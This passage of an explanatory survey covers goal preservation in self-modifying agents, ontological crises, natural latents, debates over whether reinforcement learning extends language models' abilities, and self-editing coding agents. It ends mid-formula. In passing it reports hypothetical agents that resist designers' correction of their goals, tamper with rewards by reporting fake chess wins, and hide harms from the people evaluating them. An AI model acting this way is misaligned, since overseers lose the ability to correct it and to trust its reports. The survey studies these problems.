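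Grouping would save work even for a machine that could hold all 1,000 concepts in memory, because it could check 30 instead, provided that it could tell from a group's label whether to look inside. A small memory may give people more reason to build such groups, but the puzzle experiments suggest that it also makes the puzzles harder to solve. Jones's students did better if they could look further ahead, and *The Effect of Working Memory Updating Ability on Spatial Insight Problem Solving* cites a finding that people with more spatial working memory solved the nine-dot problem faster. On these puzzles, more capacity seems to help people discover sooner that an approach won't work.

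The order of difficulty in the matchstick experiments is also specific to people. III = III + III contains 13 sticks, and a program could try every legal move in a fraction of a second. It wouldn't have learned at school that equations contain only one equals sign, or formed the habit of reading X as a single shape. A language model trained on human writing might well have picked up some of the same assumptions, so it could get stuck where a simple program wouldn't.

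Aenugu's inequality applies to any solver with a limited budget, whatever its memory. But an AI agent has no equivalent of boredom unless someone builds in a measure of progress, and an agent judged on one problem at a time has no incentive to spend effort on an abstraction that would help with later problems. Knoblich and colleagues' transfer test can also be used on AI systems. To find out whether a system has changed its representation, a researcher can give it new problems that look different but need the same change, along with others that don't need it. If it improves much more on the problems that need the change, it has probably acquired something more general than the answer to one problem. The researcher should also test it on problems for which the new view is wrong, because after 27 successes with one trick, most people were unable to see another.

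## 2003–2025: Theories of what happens to a goal when the world model changes

People who learn to see a plus sign as two movable sticks still have the goal of making the equation true. A self-improving AI system that changes how it represents the world might also change its goal, since the goal is stored in the same machine as everything else. Since the early 2000s, theorists have argued that a capable system would take care not to change its goal. The argument is fairly strong, but it assumes that the goal keeps its meaning while the rest of the system changes.

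### Why an agent would protect its goal

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any of its own code and starts with a utility function stated in formal logic. One part acts in the world, using any ordinary learning method. Another part searches for possible rewrites, each paired with a proof about it. The program carries out a rewrite only when it has proved that doing so now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone.

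If the system leaves its code alone, it keeps searching, so a rewrite has to be better than waiting for one it might find later. The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the initial code, the environment and the rewards. Under one sample axiom, the total reward increases by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.

The Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. This doesn't worry Schmidhuber, who thinks people couldn't do much with an unprovable improvement either. That seems wrong, since engineers routinely adopt changes that have passed tests but haven't been proven to help.

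The machine can also rewrite its utility function, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to the current one. A new goal would usually produce worse results by the old goal's standard, so such proofs should be rare. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard reached a similar result without requiring proofs. His agent modifies itself only if it expects a strict gain, and he showed that it will not choose to modify its utility function.

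Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008) extended the argument to almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems. In a transcript of his talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines an agent that loves books acquiring the goal of burning them. The agent's future self would work against everything the agent now wants, so the agent has a reason to prevent the change.

Omohundro allows three exceptions to his claim that agents will try to preserve their utility functions. An agent might change its utility function if the function refers to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for storing a function that is always zero. If memory is scarce, the agent might delete parts of the function that it never expects to use. It might also add a desire for revenge and show this to its rivals, so that they believe its threats.

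### When the argument holds

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed that the conclusion depends on how the agent evaluates its future. In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

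Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per move on average when it tries to win, and 0.1 once it no longer cares. Suppose also that each move counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. A steady reward of r is then worth r ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10r. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which would value the two options as follows:

| Agent | How it values the future | Keep the goal | Replace the goal |
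|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming that it will go on behaving as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present function, allowing for changes in its behaviour | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal, because no other choice can be worth more than 10. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might replace its goal or damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal, because if it replaced the goal, it would expect 0.6 from the current move, which it still chooses itself, and only 0.9 from all the moves its careless successor would make.

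Everitt and colleagues proved this in general. If a realistic agent starts out choosing the best available actions, every later version of it will choose actions that are equally good by the original utility function. The agent can still change its code, for instance to run faster. An agent therefore keeps its goal if it foresees what a modification will do and judges the result by its present utility function, and Omohundro's argument needs both conditions.

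The theorem assumes that the agent already knows the effects of every possible self-modification, which no real system does. It also leaves the agent free to tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. EURISKO's H59 did something like this when it credited itself with other heuristics' discoveries. A realistic agent also protects a bad goal as firmly as a good one, so it would resist designers who tried to correct it.

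### A goal whose terms disappear

Everitt and colleagues use a model in which a utility function scores sequences of the agent's actions and inputs, and the set of possible inputs never changes. Schmidhuber's sample axiom is also about input bits. Such a goal stays well defined whatever the agent comes to believe about the world.

De Blanc noted that defining a goal in terms of the agent's inputs would avoid ontological crises. He found this unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the world, and an input is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. Omohundro made a similar point about a chess robot that counts its wins in a register. If its goal is to maximise the number in the register, it can increase that number without playing. He recommended stating the goal in terms of what should happen in the world, but the goal then depends on the agent's model of the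 world, which may change.

One of de Blanc's examples is an agent that has learned classical physics and must keep a region at a certain temperature. Its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, or do not appear at all, the definition no longer applies to anything in its model.

De Blanc proposed translating each state of the new model into states of the old one and using the old utilities. The translation can be uncertain. If φ(o | s) is the probability that new state s corresponds to old state o, then

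new utility of s = Σₒ φ(o | s) × old utility of o.

To find φ, a program looks for two translations, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other. It takes a state in the new model, translates it into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back. This result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The program makes the same comparison in the other direction, and also compares the models' predictions of what the agent will see. It then adjusts both translations to reduce the total mismatch.

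De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second square with the old second and the new fourth with the old third. It split the middle square about equally between the old second and third. The fifth square therefore gets a utility of 1 and the others get 0, so the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc thought this was the natural answer, though he allowed a less plausible one, in which the agent stops one square short because the corridor is longer than expected.

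### Two translations that disagree

The right end is an easy case because both corridors have one. Suppose instead that the agent's goal was to stand on the third of the four squares. That square was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, but no square in the longer corridor is both. De Blanc's translation in effect measures each square from the nearer end. Another reasonable translation counts from the left, and treats the extra square as part of the old right end:

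| Square in the new corridor | Utility with de Blanc's translation | Utility when counting from the left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.496 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The agent prefers square 4 to square 3 under the first translation, and the reverse under the second. De Blanc's measure would rule out the second translation because it matches the new fourth square, where the agent sees no wall, with the old fourth square, where it saw the right end. But the measure compares only predictions, and a goal may have had a purpose that predictions don't capture. If the owner wanted a robot two steps from a door on the left, the second translation is correct because it counts from the left.

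An agent could try to keep its goal and still end up on the wrong square. A realistic agent judges a change by its present utility function, but here that function assigns values to only four squares, so it doesn't cover a corridor of five.

De Blanc described his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite list of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones.

### Diamonds made of atoms

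*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, considers an agent that has to make as much diamond as possible, where the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. This goal seems much easier to define than human values, but the designers may not know what the world is ultimately made of, and even if they do, they may not know how the agent's model represents it.

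The article describes a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent with vast computing power that treats a huge range of programs as possible explanations of its inputs. To make diamonds easy to find, the designers allow only explanations in which the world consists of classical atoms. A simple program can then count the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours in any world the agent considers possible.

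The real world follows quantum physics, so none of these explanations is true. As the agent's experiments keep producing quantum results, the simplest explanation it can still consider is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the output to its camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world that contains the computer, and would care about our world only as a means to that.

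So forbidding a change of representation doesn't necessarily protect a goal. The agent's definition of diamond stays the same, but the goal no longer refers to anything its designers care about. Better search would make this worse, because the agent would find more effective ways to pursue diamonds that don't exist.

An agent that can change its model needs a rule for restating its goal in the new model's terms. Common sense suggests replacing "carbon atom" with "nucleus containing six protons", but someone still has to decide whether to include carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same chemical bonds. A companion article, *Diamond maximizer*, includes it by counting nuclei with any number of neutrons. A designer who had never heard of neutrons couldn't have made that decision in advance. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person.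 Once we describe minds by their parts and abilities, we have to decide how much we care about a mind that has only some of them.

The agent could ask its programmers about doubtful cases, but it would also need to find "programmers" in its new model. According to Arbital, these problems are likely to appear well before an AI discovers new physics, because the agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds first. They are therefore relevant to any system that reorganises its own concepts.

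A reader of the article objects that the difficulty comes from writing the definition by hand. A system that learned what a programmer is from experience could use the same learning process to update the concept when its model of physics changed. This seems right for ordinary cases. People could recognize water before they knew about molecules, and they still could afterward. The objection is less convincing for cases like carbon-14, where past examples fit more than one new definition. The reader also accepts that getting an agent to care about things in the real world is a problem.

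### How people manage

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) describes a robot that collects loose change around a house. Its model contains everyday objects, people and pets, and its utility function takes these as inputs. A prankster upgrades the model to particle physics. The utility function then receives particles instead of coins and returns an error, and the robot crashes.

Dai thinks people are in a similar position. Our everyday model divides the world into ourselves, other people and mere matter. It treats pain almost as a label attached to a person, whereas physics contains no such labels. People avoid the crisis by keeping the everyday model, along with the values that go with it, and using physics only for particular predictions. A doctor can value a patient's comfort and calculate a dose without deciding which movements of particles count as pain.

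Dai doubts that this will always work. The everyday model couldn't handle some cases that would arise in a society with a vast number of copied minds, or with minds that merge. He also takes seriously the possibility that no principled translation of human values exists. For most people this is hardly an urgent problem. One reader pointed out that people can still easily eat apples after learning that they are made of atoms.

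Another reader suggested a more general solution. The world produces a person's mental model, which produces a judgement of value, so the two steps together lead from the world to a judgement, whatever the world is made of. For Dai's robot, engineers could keep running the old coin-recognition software alongside the new physics. The goal would keep its old meaning, but the robot would also keep every mistake in the old software.

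### Goals about hidden variables

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of abstraction, explains in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) why keeping the old model's mistakes is a serious problem. He argues that most of what people value is latent, meaning that a model infers it but doesn't observe it directly. For example, we want people we will never meet to be happy, and we want them to actually be happy, whatever we believe about them.

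Suppose an AI tries to learn our values by showing us pictures of possible worlds and asking us to rank them. We will rank a world lower if the pictures show mass graves. The AI may conclude that we object to mass graves in the news, and prefer worlds where the killing stays hidden. To avoid this, it has to aim at the latent variable, in this case whether people are killed, instead of our estimate of it.

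But the latent variable is part of our model, which may be wrong. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts that person's model will make bad predictions, but a better model won't include any ghosts whose happiness the AI could increase. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, a model's latent variables correspond to. Wentworth thinks many of them do correspond to something. For example, an alien with a very different mind could notice that trees resemble one another, and that examining one helps it predict the rest.

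### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a translation between two models' concepts must exist. Suppose a dyer fills two boxes with wool from the same vat. In Alice's model, the colour of the dye explains why the boxes match, but in Bob's the explanation might be the vat number. Alice wants to be sure that her concept can be worked out from Bob's, whichever he uses.

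Let X₁ and X₂ be the contents of the two boxes, and let Λ be a latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell use three conditions:

- Agreement: Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to what they will find in the boxes.
- Mediation: once you know Λ, one box gives no further clue about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either box is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

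They call a latent variable natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Colour satisfies both if the boxes have nothing else in common. The main theorem assumes agreement and that both Alice's and Bob's variables satisfy mediation. Alice's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if Alice's also satisfies redundancy.

The "if" part holds because each box reveals the colour, so the boxes share that information. Bob's variable has to account for everything they share, and must therefore contain the colour in some form. For the "only if" part, suppose Bob's variable is the full contents of the first box. This satisfies mediation, because someone who knows everything about the first box learns nothing more about the second by looking at the first again. Alice must then be able to work out her concept from the first box alone. Bob could equally have used the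 second box, so she must be able to work it out from that one alone too.

Another theorem in the paper shows that a translation can exist even if Alice's variable doesn't explain everything the boxes share. It requires only redundancy for her concept and mediation for Bob's. For example, if the boxes also share a smell from the vat, she can still recover the colour from any variable that accounts for both the colour and the smell.

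Real concepts satisfy these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the remaining uncertainty in bits. If each observation leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's concept, and Bob's variable satisfies mediation exactly, then Bob's variable leaves at most 2ε bits. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, so knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

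The guarantee weakens quickly as the observations become less reliable. Take a yes-or-no concept where each answer is equally likely, so that complete ignorance is 1 bit:

| How often one observation gives the right answer | Uncertainty after one observation | Most uncertainty the translation can leave |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.011 bits | 0.023 bits |
| 99% | 0.081 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |

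At 90% the guarantee is almost worthless, although the actual translation may be much better than the worst case.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas in a sealed container. Any reasonably large part of the gas is enough to determine the temperature. Collisions between molecules soon scramble almost everything else, so distant parts have little else in common. This largely answers de Blanc's worry about the agent that controls temperature. If the agent's quantum model makes the same predictions about the gas and explains what the parts of the gas share, the agent can still find temperature in that model, even if it can't find atoms.

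The corridor doesn't meet the conditions. After three moves from the left end, the old model predicts that the agent will see the right end, and the new model predicts that it won't. The theorem requires agreement only about the two observations in question, so the models can disagree elsewhere. But an agent often changes its model because the old one made bad predictions, and the theorem gives no guarantee for concepts that depended on those predictions, such as the happiness of ghosts.

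### Do human values qualify?

Many things people care about probably come close to meeting the conditions. You can recognize a tree from either half of it, and a dog from either of two photographs. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) complains that work on natural latents relies on examples like these, along with gases and biased coins, and rarely deals with friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, which matter more for alignment. The post proposes a list of test cases that runs from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness.

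The theory might extend to friendship. One afternoon is weak evidence that two people are friends, so redundancy fails if each afternoon counts as a separate observation. Wentworth and Lorell had a similar problem with 1,000 rolls of a biased die, because a single roll reveals little about the bias. They treated the first 500 rolls as one observation and the last 500 as another, and either half gives a good estimate of the bias. Likewise, either half of a ten-year friendship would usually be enough to show that the two people are friends. The halves also share other things, such as the pair's jobs and habits, but a new model that accounts for everything they share would have to contain the friendship too. This argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how many bits of uncertainty remain.

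Honesty is a harder case. One reader of the post asks whether a person who sets an ant trap, which tricks ants into carrying poison home, is being dishonest. Most people would say no, perhaps because we don't think of ourselves as communicating with ants. The reader worries that a superintelligent AI might see its dealings with us the same way. Others discuss ambushes in war, which deceive the enemy but seem different from a false surrender. One of them argues that the word "dishonest" already includes disapproval. If so, two people could agree about every observable fact of an ambush and still disagree about whether it was dishonest. Observations would then settle the question only if they included facts about the person judging.

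A reader of *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell's annual account of their research, makes a related objection. Concepts such as love and humour may be natural for human minds but not for AIs, which are built differently. One possible reply is that an AI has to predict people and will need some version of these concepts to do it well. That is reasonable for systems trained on human writing, but the optimists need a stronger conclusion, because an AI can represent what people find funny without valuing humour.

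Even when a translation exists, somebody has to find it. In *The Plan*, Wentworth and Lorell describe natural latents as a first foothold. The theory identifies what information a good summary of the world must contain, but not how a neural network stores it. A network that predicts people well may have one concept for what is good for them and another for what only looks good to them. These could both have exact translations into human terms, so designers can't use the theorem to determine which one a system's goal depends on. Researchers have only recently begun to study this question in trained models.

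## 2025–2026: Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities

A language model learns most of its concepts from human writing during pretraining, the first stage of training. Companies then train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a reward strengthens whatever worked. Because the model learns from its own attempts, many researchers hoped this stage would let it keep improving by itself. Since 2025, researchers have argued over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at finding answers it could already produce.

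### How the training works

The usual method for mathematics and programming is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It needs problems whose answers a program can check, for example by running tests on code. The model writes several solutions to a problem without being shown how to reach the answer, and the checker scores each solution 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

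A common version, GRPO, compares each solution with the others in its group. If solution i has score rᵢ, its influence on the update is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

Suppose two solutions out of eight are correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so Aᵢ is +1.73 for each correct solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and every Aᵢ is zero (the software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from that problem.

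When the model solves a problem half the time, 99% of groups of eight attempts contain both right and wrong solutions. That share falls to 8% at a success rate of 1%, and to less than 1% at a success rate of 0.1%. So with this method, the model learns most slowly from the problems that would extend what it can solve.

### Counting attempts

To find out what a model can do at all, researchers let it try many times. The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

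pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. Training could raise its success rate on that problem from 1% to 60% without enabling it to solve anything new.

Researchers don't know p, so they generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of k attempts would include a correct one:

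pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With four attempts and one success, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5.

On a whole test, pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls. Take ten problems that a model solves 1% of the time each:

| Ten problems | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training: 1% on each | 1% | 15% | 92% |
| After: 60% on each | 60% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
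| After: six always solved, four never | 60% | 60% | 60% |

### The start of the dispute

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that real training produces a milder form of the loss shown in the last row. The study compared open models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion weights, before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original "base" models usually caught up and overtook them, in mathematics, programming and problems about images.

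In one run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and also tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, other problems | pass@256, other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

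On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, a base model solved 23. After reinforcement learning, it solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed, but failed on four that the base model had solved.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit of what RLVR can achieve. They reasoned that there are far too many possible texts to explore at random, so the model tries only what pretraining has made likely. Go has fewer possible moves, which let AlphaGo's successors start from random play. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions did raise its whole pass@k curve, presumably because those solutions contained ideas it would not have tried on its own.

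One weakness of pass@k in mathematics is that a model can reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems and judged that the base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 out of 25 problems in one set and 5 out of 6 in another. They may have judged too generously. In one base-model solution they print as correct, to a problem about 900 residents and their possessions, the model makes one total 100 too small and subtracts an amount that is also 100 too small, so the errors cancel and the answer is right.

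### Problems gained and problems lost

A model can learn to solve new problems even as the total number it can solve falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and reports that some problems the base model couldn't solve became solvable, but a larger number became unsolvable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to training that commits the model to one approach too early on problems the base model solves only occasionally.

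Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, reproduced the pattern with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They pretrained it on data in which some digits were much rarer than others, then continued training it with rewards. Rewarding it mostly on rare digits at first widened the range of what it could do, but it gradually forgot the common ones. A network that began with random weights showed no such narrowing. They also found that training language models on hard problems extends their abilities most, but makes them forget easier problems. This could explain why studies disagree. In an unfamiliar subject the model has little to forget, so forgetting offsets less of what it gains.

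Long, carefully controlled training may also extend a model's range, and Cai and colleagues cite a 2025 study called ProRL as evidence. ProRL trained for more steps on a broad mix of tasks and periodically reset the reference model, a copy that the model being trained is meant to stay close to. The run in Yue and colleagues' table lacked these features, so some kinds of RLVR may not show the same decline.

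Cai and colleagues tried to get around the missing signal. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the ones it rarely or never solved. A teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, and the first model learned to imitate them. They then trained it with ordinary RLVR on problems chosen for their difficulty. They ran this cycle three times.

Five models were each tested on 560 problems. Counting each model separately, the base models failed all 256 attempts in 538 cases. After the new training, the models solved 226 of these, but the total number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so they must have failed 38 that they had solved before. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

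Results varied widely around that average. Ordinary RLVR cut one Llama model's pass@256 on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, from 73.6% to 55.4%. On the 2025 AIME, it raised Qwen3-8B from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the new method did. This increase is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit set by the base model.

The study is good evidence that training can extend what a model solves within 256 attempts, but not that rewards alone did it. Cai and colleagues didn't test the teacher's solutions without the later practice, or the choice of problems without the teacher. The teacher provided only a few dozen solutions, but these were still help from outside the model.

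A smaller experiment suggests the opposite. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), RLVR raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points on 30 mathematics problems, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, or from 20 problems solved to 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems the base model had missed, so Verma cancelled a longer run. But even if training made a quarter of such problems solvable, a sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence against new abilities, and Verma acknowledges that the experiment did not test the ProRL recipe.

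Model size may also matter. *LUMOS* (2026) reports that RLVR's advantage over imitation of worked solutions is much smaller at 32 billion weights than at 7 billion. The paper interprets this to mean that RLVR builds real ability in small models and mostly reduces the number of attempts needed in larger ones, though a gap in scores can't distinguish these two effects. The pass@k experiments described here all used open models with at most 32 billion weights, so they are weak evidence about much larger commercial models.

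### What a newly solved problem proves

Pass@k measures only what a model can do in a fixed number of attempts, so failing 256 times doesn't show that a model could never succeed. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.16%, so some of the 226 problems they count as gains may have been within the base model's reach. But luck would produce losses as readily as gains, so it can't explain 226 gains against 38 losses.

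A model might become able to solve new problems without gaining new ideas, just by getting more reliable at steps it could already do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps, and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It succeeds on about one attempt in 70,000, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If practice on easier problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model succeeds on 7.7% of attempts, and at least one of 256 attempts will almost certainly succeed.

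Conversely, a model might form a new internal concept that lets it solve familiar problems more directly, without changing pass@256 if that was already near 100%. So pass@k can show whether a model's practical range has grown or shrunk, but not whether its representation has changed. A transfer test like the one Knoblich and colleagues gave to people would be more informative about changes in representation.

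### A few decisions

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, asked which parts of a trained model's output account for its better results. They ran Qwen3-4B and its RLVR-trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote the solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions, they inserted the trained model's choice and let the base model continue.

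| What wrote the solution | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, using its own first choice at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Base model, using the trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and borrowing its opening word alone recovered 35% of the gain. Most of the other changes were ordinary differences in wording, but each one affected everything the base model wrote after it. The average solution grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217.

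In this experiment the base model could carry out most of a good solution once something else had chosen the direction at a few points. This resembles a better heuristic, because the available moves are the same. Making the base model more confident was not enough for it to make those choices itself. Zhang and colleagues also tried a sampling method that exaggerates the model's existing preferences. This raised pass@1 on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after RLVR, and did not consistently improve results on the AIME.

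The mixture also kept more variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is probably not due to chance, though its lead over the base model could be. The loss of range in ordinary RLVR may therefore be avoidable, but the mixture has to run both models at every step.

### "Aha moments"

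Base models also rethink problems, before any RLVR. In the solution about the 900 residents, the model calculates that a negative number of people own all four items, rejects this as impossible, and tries again. When the Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention to similar "aha moments" in early 2025, in which its R1 models stopped with words like "Wait" and started again, many people took them as a sign that reinforcement learning had taught models to rethink a problem.

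d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of approach in more than a million solutions, written by Qwen and Llama models at many stages of training. The tasks were mathematics, cryptic crosswords and the sliding-car puzzle that Jones gave to students. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each solution changed strategy partway through, and its judgements agreed well with those of people.

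Only 6.3% of solutions contained a change of approach, and it rarely helped. In mathematics, the smallest model got 14.4% of solutions right when it changed approach and 32.7% when it didn't. Part of this gap exists because models change approach more often on hard problems. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled for which problem was being solved, the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8. They found no sign that changes of approach became more useful as training went on.

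Crosswords were a partial exception. A cryptic clue has a misleading surface meaning, so solving it usually requires reading the words in a new way. The model solved 20.1% of clues when it changed approach and 9.6% when it didn't, but this difference was no longer statistically clear after controlling for the clue. The model almost never solved the car puzzles, whether or not it changed approach.

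Asking a model to reconsider after it had finished a problem worked better. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did this, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The model corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues instead forced their base model to write "Wait" at fixed points in the middle of a solution, and its pass@1 fell from 10% to 4.5%. Interrupting a model seems to help only when it has something to reconsider.

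These results count against treating "Wait" as evidence of insight, much as Ormerod and Ross warn against relying on people's feeling of "aha". They don't show that models never restructure a problem, because the method would miss a change of approach that the model doesn't write down.

### Inside the network

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined the internal activity of OLMo-2-1B, a model with one billion weights, at 13 points during RLVR on school arithmetic. They planted errors in the model's solutions and trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to this activity, to detect them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the main probe scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, with no clear trend. Another probe, trained to distinguish early versions of the model from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to 0.5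 during the reasoning.

This model's representation of arithmetic errors apparently stayed the same while its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. But that representation is only one of the model's many features, and the first version examined had already had 200 steps of training, so the comparison would miss any earlier change. The model's pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, but on 128 problems that is only about three more solved.

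Nguyen and colleagues found broader signs of stability. The language models they examined kept nearly the same features after RLVR, and a simple approximation predicted much of their behaviour:

new output ≈ old output + (sensitivity of the old output to each weight) × (change in that weight).

When this holds, training mostly adjusts how strongly existing features affect the output, rather than adding new ones. They think prolonged training on hard problems can move a model out of this state.

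Verma's measurements also suggest small, concentrated changes. Half of the total change in token probabilities occurred at 5% of tokens, mostly ones where the base model had been unsure. This concentration is partly mathematical, because the same adjustment that moves a probability from 50% to 62% moves one of 99.9% by less than 0.1 percentage points. No weight among the model's 14.8 billion changed by more than 1% of the typical spread of weights in its part of the network.

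But small changes in weights can have large effects. The same training cut the model's score on AIME problems from 45.8% to 22.2% when it reasoned at length before answering. How far the weights move is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has gained or lost an ability. A more direct test would be to leave a particular concept, such as zero, out of a model's training and see whether rewards alone lead the model to invent it.

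## 2025–2026: Agents that rewrite their own code

An AI system can also improve itself without retraining, by editing its harness, the software around its language model. EURISKO edited its own rules in the 1980s, but random edits to the longer ones nearly always broke them. Language models have made self-editing practical because they can read a program and write a change that has a fair chance of working.

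The systems of 2025 and 2026 mostly use the same loop. A language model proposes a change to a program, and the system tests the changed program and keeps or discards the new version. The versions it keeps become starting points for more changes. The systems differ mainly in which program the loop can change.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve repeatedly revise candidate solutions. People supply a starting program and an automatic scorer, and a language model writes variants of the best programs so far. AlphaEvolve can also adjust the instructions in its own prompts. Cao and Yang point out that people set the representation, the objective and the scorer, which then stay fixed. These systems can find new solutions, but each discovery does little to change how they search.

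### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, built around a language model whose weights never change. The agent has a tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system then goes through 80 rounds of the following steps:

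- It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
- A second model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
- The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
- The copy attempts 10 coding tasks, and then more if it does well enough.
- The copy joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to

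1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n),

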